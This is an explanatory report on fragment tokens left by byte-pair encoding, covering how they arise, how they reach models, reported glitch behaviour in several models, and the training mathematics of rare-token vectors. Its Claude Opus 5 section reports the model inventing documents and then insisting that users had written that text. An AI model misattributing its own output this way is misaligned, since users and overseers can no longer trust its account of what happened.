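# Fragment tokens in byte-pair-encoded vocabularies and unstable language-model behaviour

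## How byte-pair encoding leaves fragments in the vocabulary

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is the usual method for choosing the pieces of text that a large language model works with. It builds long pieces by joining shorter ones, and it keeps the shorter ones even when the long ones make them nearly useless. For example, the vocabulary of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has an entry for " practition", with a leading space. That string rarely appears in English outside "practitioner" and "practitioners", which both have their own entries. Researchers have called such leftovers junk tokens, scaffold tokens and intermediate merge residues. This report uses the plainer name fragment tokens.

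Some of these researchers also think that fragments make models unstable. *LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) says that models are more prone to errors when they encounter one. *Pruned BPE* (Shao, 2026) says only that the model may learn fragments less well. Shao measured the length of encoded text and trained no language model, so the paper cannot show whether fragments make models unstable.

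### Tokens, vectors and prediction

A language model computes with numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens. Each token is an entry in a fixed list, the vocabulary, and may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few bytes. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with vocabularies of between 32,000 and 262,000 entries. Each entry has an identifying number, and the model receives only these numbers.

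For each number the model looks up an input vector (also called an embedding), a long row of learned numbers that stands for the token. The layers of the network turn the vectors of the text so far into one final vector, $h$. To predict the next token, the model compares $h$ with a second set of learned vectors, the output vectors, one for every entry in the vocabulary. In the usual design the score of token $t$ is the dot product of $h$ with its output vector $u_t$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

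$$p(t \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{h \cdot u_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{h \cdot u_s}}$$

The sum used to normalize the probabilities covers every token in the vocabulary, fragments included. Some models use the same vectors for input and output, which is called tying the embeddings. Training runs the model over a very large text and gradually adjusts its parameters, including these vectors, to give a higher probability to the token that came next.

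A human reader can see that the string " practition" is part of " practitioner", but the model receives them as the token IDs 17629 and 32110. Nothing in this arithmetic relates the two tokens' vectors, so the model has to learn any connection between them from the training text.

### Training and encoding

Philip Gage published BPE in 1994 as a way to compress data, and machine-translation researchers later adapted it to build vocabularies. The byte-level version, which Shao sets out in full, goes like this:

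1. Cut the tokenizer's training text into chunks, roughly words, and keep a single leading space attached to the word after it. No token may cross a chunk boundary.
2. Break every chunk into bytes. The 256 possible byte values are the first entries in the vocabulary.
3. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs and take the most frequent pair, (a, b).
4. Add the joined token ab to the vocabulary, and write the merge rule "join a and b into ab" at the end of an ordered list.
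5. Replace every neighbouring a and b in the text with ab. Return to step 3 until the vocabulary has the planned size.

The tokenizer uses the same list of merge rules to encode new text. It splits the text into chunks and then bytes, finds the neighbouring pairs that have a merge rule, applies the rule that BPE learned earliest, and repeats until no rule applies. A given text therefore always yields the same sequence of tokens, called its canonical tokenization. Because the merges follow the order in which BPE learned the rules, the resulting tokens are not necessarily the longest or most sensible pieces.

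Sun and colleagues explain that OpenAI's tiktoken library differs from this by storing the merged tokens without recording which two parts made each one. Different pairs of neighbours can therefore merge into the same entry during encoding. If BPE learned "abcd" from "ab" and "cd", tiktoken can also build it from "a" and "bcd" if "bcd" is an earlier token.

### Where the leftover comes from

Suppose a text contains "xyz" 97 times and "xy" followed by some other letter 3 times, and the letters x, y and z occur nowhere else. The pair (x, y) occurs 100 times and the pair (y, z) 97 times, so BPE makes "xy" first. Now "xy" is followed by "z" 97 times, and BPE merges the two into "xyz".

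| | x | y | z | xy | xyz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any merge | 100 | 100 | 97 | – | – |
| After "xy" | 0 | 0 | 97 | 100 | – |
| After "xyz" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 97 |

The vocabulary keeps both "xy" and "xyz". Byte-pair encoding added "xy" because it occurred 100 times, but 97 of those occurrences then became part of "xyz". The model's training text therefore contains "xy" as a separate token only three times.

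The general rule is a subtraction. The standalone count of a token, the number of times it appears as a token in its own right, is

$$\text{standalone}(t) = C(t) - \sum_{m} A_m(t)$$

where $C(t)$ is the number of occurrences at the moment BPE made $t$, and $A_m(t)$ is the number that a later merge $m$ uses up. Lian, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Scaffold-BPE*, rely on the same bookkeeping: a token's count falls only when a merge takes that token as one of its two parts.

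Several longer tokens can absorb the same fragment. In one of Shao's vocabularies, "Department", "department" and "apartment" together absorb nearly all occurrences of "artment". The same happens to " practition" in GPT-2, whose tokens are numbered in order of creation. The fragment is number 17629, " practitioners" is 24068 and " practitioner" is 32110, so the plural was created about 8,000 merges before the singular. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found 13 standalone cases of " practition" in OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. Sometimes the very next merge absorbs the fragment. Sun and colleagues point to a four-character Chinese idiom, 莫名其妙 ("confusing"), which is entry 115135 in the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen models. Entry 115134 is its first three characters, which are never used by themselves in Chinese.

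However, a short token that appears inside longer ones is not always a leftover. Lian and colleagues contrast "zona", which occurs mostly inside "Arizona", with "ing", which is still used often because many words ending in "ing" have no token of their own. In their vocabulary, for example, "connecting" becomes "connect" and "ing".

Papers use different criteria to separate the two cases. Sun and colleagues divide a token's standalone count by its count at creation, which gives 0.03 for the toy "xy". They also consider how varied a token's neighbours are. Only a few endings follow a fragment such as " includ", whereas many different tokens follow "re", so they keep "re" however often longer tokens absorb it. In *BPE Gets Picky*, Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024) calculate the share of a token's occurrences that each merge consumes, here 0.97. Lian and colleagues compare the token's standalone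 count with the count of the next pair in the queue, so "xy" is a scaffold token if that pair occurs more than 3 times.

These definitions differ so much that estimates of how common fragments are cannot agree closely. Lian and colleagues classify about 6% of a 32,000-entry vocabulary as fragments. Sun and colleagues classify between 4% (the multilingual model BLOOM) and 10% (Google's Gemma 3) of plain-ASCII entries as fragments, though they give one of their cut-offs as 0.15 in one place and 0.25 in another. Under Shao's stricter settings, fragments make up less than 3% of vocabularies of 8,000 to 18,000 entries. These results probably don't justify an estimate more precise than "a few per cent".

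### Junk tokens, and why BPE keeps them

Later papers cite the explanation in *Byte Pair Encoding is Suboptimal for Language Model Pretraining* (Bostrom and Durrett, 2020), which considers three tokens that almost always occur as a group. BPE can join only two tokens at a time, so it has to make a pair first and then attach the third, and the pair stays in the vocabulary as an intermediate "junk" token. The paper compares BPE with Unigram, which starts with every substring that occurs more than once and prunes the ones that contribute least to the probability of the whole text. Unigram doesn't need intermediate tokens to build longer ones, so it leaves none in the vocabulary.

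Bostrom and Durrett ranked the entries of two English vocabularies, one BPE and one unigram, by frequency. Both had what they call a "dead zone" of entries much rarer than the rest, and BPE's was about 1,500 entries larger, a surplus they attributed to junk tokens. In the 20,000-entry vocabularies they then used to train models for comparison, 1,500 entries would be 7.5%, which is close to the later estimates. But the 1,500 is the difference in size between the two dead zones, not a count of fragments. Most of the dead zone comes from rare characters in English Wikipedia, many of them Chinese and Japanese.

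Deleting the fragments would disable useful tokens that are built from them. In the toy example, if the rule that joins "x" and "y" is removed, "xy" never forms, so the rule that joins "xy" and "z" can never apply. The text "xyz" then becomes three tokens, and the useful token "xyz" stays in the vocabulary but is never produced. Tang and colleagues found the same problem in Qwen3.8-27B. When they deleted the merge rule for "rastructure", the word "Infrastructure" split into three tokens instead of one. The model had passed all their simple tests on the word (repeating it, spelling it and counting its characters), but after the deletion it no longer passed all of them.

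So the merge rule has to stay, but the model may not need a vector for the result. A tokenizer can build "xy" internally, use it to reach "xyz", and split any remaining "xy" back into x and y before it passes the sequence to the model. Shao's method does this. All 419 tokens that it hid in one 18,000-entry vocabulary were still direct or indirect parts of visible tokens. In standard BPE, every merge result gets a number and vectors.

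### Other rare tokens that look like fragments

Most lists of problematic tokens include both fragments and tokens that are rare for other reasons. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) searched the vocabularies of many open models for tokens that had received little training, and its categories help to separate the causes of rarity.

| Group | Why the vocabulary has it | Why the model seldom meets it | Example |
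|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments | BPE needed it on the way to a longer token | The longer token absorbs it | "rastructure" |
| Over-represented whole strings | It was frequent in the tokenizer's training text | The model's own training text hardly contains it | " SolidGoldMagikarp" |
| Partial UTF-8 tokens | Byte-level BPE assembles characters from bytes | The finished character absorbs it | the bytes 83 BD, common to 能 and 都 |
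| Reserved and unreachable tokens | Developers added it by hand, or made a configuration error | Ordinary text does not produce it | placeholders for later use |

A single document can make a string over-represented in a tokenizer's training data. This data is public for StarCoder2, a family of models for program code, and Land and Bartolo traced several of its long, strange tokens to one document that repeats a run-together "Lorem ipsum" text to illustrate variable names in Java. These tokens are rare in the model's training data because the tokenizer was trained on a different mixture of text, not because longer tokens absorbed them.

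An unreachable token is one that the tokenizer never outputs for any text. Land and Bartolo test for this by turning a token into its string and encoding the string again. If this doesn't return the original token, the token is unreachable. More than 1,400 emoji entries in Cohere's Command R models fail the test. Fragment tokens are rare, but they normally pass. Typing "rastructure" alone, for example, produces the token "rastructure".

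The groups overlap, so an example that belongs to more than one can mislead. GPT-2's vocabulary contains the username " TheNitromeFan" and also " TheNitrome", which Land and Bartolo list as a fragment of it. " TheNitrome" is rare both because the tokenizer merges it into the full username and because the username itself is scarce in ordinary text. A model's failure on " TheNitrome" is therefore weak evidence about " includ", which is a fragment of very common words.

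The token " davidjl" belongs with the over-represented strings, although it looks like a fragment of a username. In *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, Willison tentatively connects it with the Reddit user davidjl123, who made 163,477 posts in a forum devoted to counting. The GPT tokenizers separate letters from digits before any merging starts, so BPE could never have made a token for the full name, and " davidjl" is the longest token it could have made from it.

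Most partial UTF-8 tokens originate as fragments. UTF-8, the standard way to store text as bytes, uses two to four bytes for each character outside the basic English set, and byte-level BPE joins these bytes in steps, just as it joins letters. Unlike other fragments, an incomplete character cannot be displayed, so nobody can simply ask a model to repeat one. The byte values F5 to FF never occur in valid UTF-8, so their single-byte tokens are not fragments of any character, but many vocabularies include them because BPE started from all 256 byte values.

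### How a fragment reaches a model

A fragment appears in the input whenever its text occurs without the usual continuation. Typing errors are the most common recorded cause. The contexts that *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* recovered for " practition" include the misspellings "practitiones", "practitioneers" and "practitionner", as well as "practitioned", used as a verb. An error can also leave the end of a word as a separate token. In an example from Sun and colleagues, "assembly" is normally one token, but typing a third s splits it into "ass" and "sembly".

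A word that is cut off or split can also leave a fragment such as " practition" standing alone. Some of the 13 cases of " practition" came from line breaks in the middle of the word. A prompt that stops partway through a word has the same effect. So would a stray space inside the word, which often occurs in text extracted from scanned pages.

In program code, fragments often appear because of what precedes the word. A full stop directly before "assembly" can join with the word's first letters, and Sun and colleagues show ".assembly" splitting into ".as" and "sembly". Abbreviated names can also produce fragments. After a space, a database column called "practition_id" would give GPT-2 the fragment "practition" followed by an underscore.

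Correctly spelled English can produce fragments too. The Qwen tokenizer encodes " corruptions" as " cor" and "ruptions", and " democratically" as " democr" and "atically". Sun and colleagues class "ruptions", " democr" and "atically" as residues. The vocabulary contains " corruption" and "s", but the tokenizer doesn't use them for " corruptions" because an older merge rule applies to the letters first.

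The model can also generate a fragment. It scores every vocabulary entry at every step, so " practition" is always a candidate for the next token, and "er" may follow it. The reader sees the ordinary word "practitioner", but the model's context contains a pair of tokens that the tokenizer would not have produced from that word.

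## Reports of odd behaviour from individual models

In February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that OpenAI's GPT-3 models could not repeat certain strings. They found these strings by accident while using GPT-2 and GPT-J (an open model with the same vocabulary) to group tokens by the closeness of their input vectors. A few odd entries, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", kept appearing near the centres of the groups. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat that token, it answered "distribute". For " TheNitromeFan", it answered "182".

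Rumbelow and Watkins then tested all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary by putting each into a "Please repeat" prompt for davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. Simple pattern matching ruled out all but a few thousand tokens, and they then asked ChatGPT to copy out the rest in lists of fifty. This left 374 tokens, which they sorted into about 133 "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused" ones.

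Rumbelow and Watkins classed most of the word fragments as "merely confused". ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website", "ignty" as "sovereignty" and "ysics" as "physics". It was easy to get ChatGPT to produce these strings in other ways, but very hard to get it to produce them alone. Rumbelow and Watkins found this only mildly interesting and concentrated on the tokens that made the models stall, invent things or insult the user, so the list that made glitch tokens famous leaves out most of the fragments their test had caught.

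Most of the fragments on Rumbelow and Watkins's list of 141 candidate "weird" tokens are pieces of strings that are themselves strange. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), arranges these fragments into nested families. "GoldMagikarp", for example, is part of " SolidGoldMagikarp". When they asked GPT-3 for " TheNitrome", it replied that the user couldn't repeat back the string " newcom". The longest token in these families also fails, so absorption into a longer token need not be the cause. The token " practition" is a piece of common English words, and it seems to be the only such token on the list.

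Rumbelow and Watkins estimated that " newcom" occurred in about 15% of many thousands of completions, all from prompts about other, stranger tokens. " newcom" is a piece of "newcomer", yet the models easily repeated it when asked to. "slaught", "senal" and " volunte" also appeared as answers, though far less often. GPT-3 could therefore produce a fragment that nothing in the prompt called for. GPT-2 and GPT-J didn't do this with " newcom", and OpenAI had not published GPT-3's vectors, so the cause remained a guess.

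### Claude 2.1, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In 2024 Land and Bartolo applied what they had learned from open models to closed ones, whose weights are private. They replaced the "please repeat" request with a programming task. The prompt contained a Python list named "passwords" and asked the model to put each element on its own line. It also warned the model never to change a value, however strange, because the user's application would break. This makes errors easier to interpret, because a model that changes "ysics" to "physics" in conversation may be correcting an apparent typo, but a password should be copied exactly.

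Anthropic had released a tokenizer for Claude 2, so Land and Bartolo could search it for likely fragments by looking for long tokens contained in even longer ones. They found "CandidateFaciNum" inside "iCandidateFaciNum", "TrileptonPatTuple" inside "TrileptonPatTupleMC" and "BFrontend" inside "DVBFrontend". Some of these candidates caused errors in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models. Anthropic notes in its code that the released tokenizer is not accurate for Claude 3, so the strings were probably no longer single tokens.

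This is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison among the case reports, but it is a loose one because Anthropic changed much more than the tokenizer between the two generations. The candidates also look like names from specialised program code. The full name "TrileptonPatTupleMC" is unlikely to be common either, and its rarity may be why Claude 2.1 had trouble with these fragments.

OpenAI's tokenizers are public, and several open models use the same one as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Land and Bartolo therefore tested OpenAI's models on tokens that had received little training in the open models. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens, among them " ForCanBeConverted", "$PostalCodesNL" and "useRalative". In some answers, the model replaced the string with an invented one and then couldn't tell the two apart. In others, it began repeating itself. Willison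 recorded a similar error with " davidjl", which GPT-4 treated as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

Few of these tokens are clear cases of fragments. " ForCanBeConverted" looks like one, because Qwen's vocabulary, which extends the same OpenAI vocabulary, also contains " ForCanBeConvertedToF". But Land and Bartolo give the longer token as an example of an under-trained token too. GPT-4o has a new vocabulary and fails on new strings, including some that seem to come from Chinese lottery advertisements.

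### " practition" in GPT-2

*A New Class of Glitch Tokens* (September 2024) examined " practition" more closely. It treated such fragments as a separate class of glitch token, which it called "subtoken artifacts". Its evidence is a table of counts from OpenWebText and an informal report of GPT-2's behaviour.

| Fragment | Count | Reported behaviour | Some containing tokens, with their counts |
|---|---|---|---|
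| " practition" | 13 | like a glitch token | " practitioner" 9,942; " practitioners" 14,646 |
| "ortunately" | 14 | like a glitch token | " fortunately" 10,768; "Fortunately" 15,667 |
| " volunte" | 34 | normal | " volunteer" 20,037; " volunteers" 20,284 |
| " behavi" | 65 | no separate result | " behavior" 20,609; " behaviour" 20,497 |

The counts are probably numbers of files, not of occurrences. A related catalogue, *glitch token catalog almost a full clear*, counts how many of 20,610 OpenWebText files contain each token, and the highest figure in the table above is 20,609. The 13 quoted examples of " practition" also come from 13 different files. The difference hardly matters for a rare token, but a common word can occur many times in one file, so the gap in occurrences between " practition" and " practitioner" is probably wider than 13 to 9,942.

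I'd be careful about drawing a simple rule from these results. At first sight, they suggest that a fragment fails if it appeared about a dozen times in training and works if it appeared in a few dozen files.

The rule rests on three fragments, and the post gives neither the prompts nor the number of trials behind the word "behaved". The tokens " petertodd" and "ertodd", both on Rumbelow and Watkins's "weird" list, also fit the rule badly, with counts of 29 and 125. "ertodd" is in more than three times as many files as the well-behaved " volunte". By contrast, "ortunately" is on neither of their lists. Rumbelow and Watkins tested GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which were trained on different text from GPT-2, so these results don't refute the rule for GPT-2, but they do make a fixed threshold look doubtful.

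*A New Class of Glitch Tokens* also suggests a way to find such tokens without any training data. If a fragment hardly ever occurs outside a longer token, the two should have close token numbers, because BPE creates them at nearly the same time. This works for " TheNitrome" and " TheNitromeFan", numbered 42,089 and 42,090, but it would miss " practition", whose number is more than 6,000 below that of " practitioners".

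All three "practition" tokens are also in the vocabularies of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the leftover fragment is not peculiar to GPT-2's data. The post suggests, without testing this, that these larger models should have less trouble with the fragment because misspellings and line breaks would supply enough stray examples for them to learn it.

### DeepSeek-V3 and r1

A January 2025 survey found many more fragments in a large modern model. It covered DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and r1, a version trained to reason at length before it answers. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, describes the basic test, in which the model was told to repeat the requested string and nothing else.

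The surveyor started with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and removed those with non-standard characters, including the Chinese tokens and partial UTF-8 tokens, which left 70,698. He or she then gave V3 each remaining token twice, in slightly different formats, discarded uninteresting failures by hand, such as added spaces or a refusal to repeat a slur, and grouped the rest by appearance.

Fragments formed the simplest group. The model often replaced a fragment with the word that contains it, such as "CHANTABILITY" with "MERCHANTABILITY", a word common in software licences. Replacing "ysics" with "physics" is the same kind of error. It probably happens because the fragment appeared in the model's training data almost only inside that word. These errors are close to the input and easy to predict.

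Other tokens produced much less predictable answers. Willison mentions " Nameeee", which the model sometimes took for an emoji and sometimes for a mathematical expression. r1 sometimes read it as the marker that ends its reasoning, and its reasoning then became confused and stopped. Several Cebuano and other non-English words were replaced in the output by apparently unrelated words.

One pair from the survey falls between the two groups. "kasarangang" is a Cebuano word for "moderate", and "asarangang" is a token that seems never to occur as a word on its own. V3 did not complete the fragment to "kasarangang". When asked to define it, the model usually read it as a word beginning with "a", such as "angle" or "Angstrom". It also tended to replace the full word with words beginning with "k". So a model may read a fragment as its containing word only when it knows that word well. This pattern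 holds for " TheNitrome" but not for " practition".

### GPT-5 and gpt-oss

OpenAI kept GPT-4o's vocabulary for later models. According to OpenAI's documentation, gpt-oss, a pair of models with public weights, uses a 201,088-token tokenizer that extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. Anyone can therefore examine the vectors in gpt-oss for suspicious tokens and try the same strings on OpenAI's closed models. In one such trial in September 2025, GPT-5 was asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and instead answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people".

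That string is a whole word, and most of the Chinese strings from the same search are phrases from gambling and adult websites, not fragments of common words. The clearest fragments gave milder results. GPT-4o spelled "CHANTABILITY" as "Chanceability", and GPT-4o mini had trouble reversing "ILLISECONDS", the end of "MILLISECONDS". However, language models also make mistakes when they spell or reverse ordinary words. Without the same task on "MILLISECONDS" for comparison, these errors are weak evidence about the effect of fragments.

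No one seems to have shown publicly that a fragment token caused odd behaviour in OpenAI's models after GPT-5 or in Anthropic's since Claude 3. The best-known recent "glitch" in a Claude model has a different explanation.

### Claude Opus 5 and text that looks unfinished

In late July 2026, users found that the newly released Claude Opus 5 gave bizarre answers to the message "see the below —". *What Claude Saw Below* dates the first variants of the message to 27 July and this wording to 29 July. The model might write a short story, a fragment of mathematics or a whole conversation between an imaginary user and itself. When users asked why, it insisted that they had written the text. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a post on LessWrong, gave the phrase its name, which suggests a similarity to the glitch token " SolidGoldMagikarp".

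The most systematic tests are in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, a post on the hobby blog Austin’s Nerdy Things. The blogger had Claude run the experiments and draft the analysis, with another company's model as reviewer, so the interpretation deserves some caution. The tests consisted of 649 calls through Amazon's Bedrock service and 720 through Anthropic's own interface, and the raw responses are public.

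The blog's triggers were ordinary pieces of Markdown, a notation for formatting text. Two hash signs, which open a heading, produced replies averaging 1,849 tokens. Three hyphens, which make a dividing line, produced replies averaging 1,326 tokens. Two hyphens have no such meaning, and the model correctly replied that the message looked empty. An HTML tag for the same dividing line had no effect either. Hash signs and hyphens are extremely common in training text, so a token that was rare in training is unlikely to be the cause.

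Austin's Nerdy Things also tried cutting a word short. After "The quick brown fo", the model replied in all 12 trials that the message seemed cut off. When a similar cut came in a document header, such as "title: The Carto" below a line of hyphens, the model continued the document. A broken word was therefore not enough to trigger the behaviour in plain prose. However, the plain-prose test used only one sentence, which ended in two common letters, so it doesn't test a rare fragment.

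The strongest evidence comes from changing the instructions while keeping the user's message the same. With no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), a message of three hyphens led Claude to produce a document in 7 to 10 of 12 trials. After the blogger added a line telling Claude that it was chatting with a user through a messaging interface, it produced a document in 0 of 24. The added line indicated that the hyphens were a message from a person rather than the start of a document.

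Most accounts agree that the model was continuing text that looked unfinished, as it would have before it was trained as an assistant. Anthropic had made no public comment when *What Claude Saw Below* appeared, so this remains an outside interpretation. By then the behaviour had become hard to reproduce in Opus 5, possibly because Anthropic had patched it. But the case shows that a model can misread its input, invent content and confuse who is speaking without any sign of a fragment token in the prompt.

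### Why cases cannot give a rate

Most case reports omit how often ordinary strings fail the same test. Rumbelow and Watkins did report this, for a test in which they showed three models three examples of a string repeated exactly and then asked for a fourth.

| Model | 85 anomalous tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 repeated (21%) | 82 | 89 |
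| GPT-2 XL | 43 repeated (51%) | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-J | 17 repeated (20%) | 100 | 100 |

All three models did much worse on the anomalous tokens than on ordinary words, so the effect is real. But GPT-2 small also failed on 18 of 100 ordinary words, so one failed attempt at "ortunately" in that model would be very weak evidence that the token is anomalous. The results also don't separate fragments from other tokens among the 85 anomalous ones.

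Repeating a test can also change the answer. Rumbelow and Watkins found that many anomalous tokens gave different completions on different runs, even at temperature zero. In the Opus 5 tests, ten identical messages of three hyphens drew replies ranging from 17 to 4,867 tokens. The DeepSeek survey includes a strange response to the token "Espesye" that the surveyor could never reproduce.

The reports also favour memorable output. *What Claude Saw Below* draws on several hundred responses and quotes a small selection. People have no reason to post about a fragment that the model copies correctly, so the published cases cannot show what proportion of fragments cause trouble.

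If a closed model's tokenizer is private, an outsider can't confirm that a suspected fragment reaches the model as one token. The model may also change. When asked to repeat " Smartstocks", ChatGPT first answered "Followers", then "406" a couple of weeks later, and after that it stalled at the opening quotation mark. Nine days after the original post, Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT.

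## What training does to the vector of a rare token

Most explanations of these cases start from the idea that the token appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn a good vector for it. The mathematics of training supports part of this idea, since a rare token's vectors depend heavily on chance and on a handful of examples. It does not establish how the model will behave when it processes such a token.

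### The input vector

At each training step, the model reads a batch of text and predicts every next token. The loss for one prediction is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The training program then computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased, and moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

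The input vector $e_t$ of token $t$ enters this computation only at the positions where $t$ stands in the text. If $x_j$ is the vector that the model looks up at position $j$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_t} = \sum_{j\,:\,t_j = t} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}$$

If a batch doesn't contain $t$, the sum has no terms, so the gradient is zero. Almost no batch contains a fragment such as " practition".

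Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a small number $\eta$, the learning rate. If the token occurs $k$ times in one pass over the data, and $g_i$ is the gradient from its $i$-th occurrence, the vector ends up at

$$e_t^{\text{end}} = e_t^{\text{start}} - \eta \sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i$$

The whole movement is a combination of $k$ gradients, so it lies in a space of at most $k$ dimensions. The smallest GPT-2 model uses vectors of 768 numbers. In a model of that size with separate input and output vectors, the 13 recorded cases of " practition" could move its vector in at most 13 dimensions. In the other 755 it would keep the random values it started with. (GPT-2 itself ties the two vectors, which changes the result, as explained below.)

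A gradient has no component in a direction where a small move would not change the loss. The 755 leftover dimensions are therefore, to a first approximation, those that made no difference in the 13 places where the token occurred. They may well matter in a different kind of context, and a prompt that asks the model to repeat the bare string is quite unlike a misspelling in a news article.

Developers rarely train large models with plain gradient descent. The usual method is Adam, which Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, describe as the most widely used for language models. For every number in the vector, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, $m$, and of its square, $v$. The update is

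$$e \leftarrow e - \eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \epsilon}$$

where the hats mark a correction for the first steps of training and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because Adam divides each number by its own $\sqrt{\hat v}$, the step no longer points along the gradient, and the limit of $k$ dimensions fails. A single occurrence can change all 768 numbers. But the same 13 contexts still supply all the information.

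Adam also enlarges the update from each rare occurrence. If a token has been absent for thousands of steps, its $v$ has faded to almost nothing, so Adam divides the next gradient by roughly its own size. With common settings (averaging constants of 0.9 for $m$ and 0.95 for $v$), one occurrence moves each number in the vector by about six times the learning rate in total, whatever the gradient's size. At a learning rate of 0.0003, that is about 0.0018, or 9% of the typical size of GPT-2's starting values (0.02). Thirteen occurrences that all push a number in the same direction would shift it by slightly more than its starting value, and thirteen that push in random directions would shift it by about a third of that value. The resulting vector mixes its random starting values with what training added. Some of what training added is also noise, because a number with a negligible gradient moves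 as far as one with a large gradient.

### Weight decay

Many training recipes also shrink the parameters slightly at every step, which discourages needlessly large values. In the form commonly used with Adam, this weight decay multiplies each parameter by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. A token that does not occur for $n$ steps keeps this fraction of its length:

$$(1 - \eta\lambda)^n \approx e^{-\eta\lambda n}$$

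With a constant learning rate of 0.0003, a weight decay of 0.1 and 100,000 steps, the exponent is −3 and the vector shrinks to about 5% of its original length. In practice the learning rate falls during training. If it falls to zero along the usual cosine curve, its average is half the peak value, and the vector keeps about 22% of its length.

Decay also weakens the effect of early examples. If 13 occurrences are spread evenly over the 100,000 steps, the vector loses about a fifth of its length between occurrences, and only about 5% of the first one's contribution remains at the end. A few stray misspellings late in training could therefore shape the vector more than earlier examples, although a falling learning rate works against this by making the late steps smaller.

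Weight decay shortens a vector without changing its direction. Most current models rescale the vector before it enters the first layer, so that layer may receive an input of ordinary length pointing in a largely random direction. However, the layers add their outputs to the original, unscaled vector, and a very short vector contributes little to the running total.

Whether any of this happens depends on a detail of the training code. Land and Bartolo found three different practices in open models:

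| Weight decay applies to | Models | Input vector of a token that never occurs |
|---|---|---|
| All rows of the input matrix | OLMo v1.7 | Shrinks almost to zero |
| Only rows used in the current batch | GPT-NeoX, Pythia | Keeps its starting value |
| No rows | OLMo v1 | Keeps its starting value |

Land and Bartolo suggest that the choice about weight decay may affect how well models learn rare tokens, but they know of no systematic comparison in recent language models. Their own results can't settle the question, because the models they tested also differ in training data. OLMo v1.7 and Pythia 6.7B both use the GPT-NeoX tokenizer, and a repetition test confirmed 175 of 993 suspect tokens as under-trained in OLMo but only 14 of 993 in Pythia. Pythia's developers trained it on essentially the same text used to train the tokenizer, and OLMo's did not, which could explain the gap without any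 effect from weight decay.

### The output vector

Output vectors have the opposite problem. Every one of them takes part in every prediction, through the softmax sum. If $y$ is the token that came next, the loss is

$$-\log p_y = -h \cdot u_y + \log \sum_s e^{h \cdot u_s}$$

Differentiating with respect to $u_t$ gives $p_t\,h$, minus a further $h$ if $t$ was the correct token. Over all positions $i$ in the batch, this adds up to

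$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_t} = \sum_i \left(p_{t|i} - \mathbb{1}[y_i = t]\right) h_i$$

At positions where $t$ is the correct token, the bracket is negative and the update moves $u_t$ towards $h_i$. At all other positions, the update moves $u_t$ away from $h_i$, in proportion to the probability the model gave $t$.

If a token is never the correct next token, training only pushes its output vector away from the hidden states. These hidden states are the same for all such tokens, so their vectors drift in a common direction, roughly opposite to the average $h$. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk call this the "common enemy effect", a term from Biś, Podkorytov and Liu (2021). The effect is regular enough for Land and Bartolo to detect such tokens by averaging the output vectors of tokens known to be unused and looking for others that point the same way.

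Under the formula, two unused tokens that start with the same output vector get the same probability and the same gradient at every step, so their vectors stay identical. In *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) found 478 reserved tokens in the open model MiniCPM5-2B that share the same output vector. Their input vectors are exactly zero, apparently because the developers zeroed them, so the developers may also have set the output vectors by hand.

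Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, consider a token that never appears in training, with every other parameter held fixed. Suppose some direction $v$ satisfies $v \cdot h_i < 0$ for every hidden state. Moving $u_t$ along $v$ then lowers the token's score everywhere, so the loss keeps falling the further the vector moves, and the ideal vector is infinitely long. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states (the smallest convex shape that contains them all) does not contain the origin, and they argue that this is nearly always true in practice.

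For a token that appears occasionally, Gao and colleagues split the text into sentences without the token and a small share $\varepsilon$ of sentences with it. Under conditions on the shape of the two losses, the best vector for the whole text differs from the best vector for the first part by a distance $d$ with

$$d^2 \le \frac{4\varepsilon B}{\alpha - \varepsilon(\alpha + \beta)}$$

$\alpha$ measures how sharply the loss on the first part curves around its minimum, while $B$ and $\beta$ respectively limit the size and the downward curvature of the loss on the second. When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the token's vector ends up almost where it would have been if the token had never occurred. The sentences without one rare token are nearly the same as the sentences without another, so the two tokens' vectors end up close to each other. But the theorem compares ideal end points, and a real training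 run may stop well short of them.

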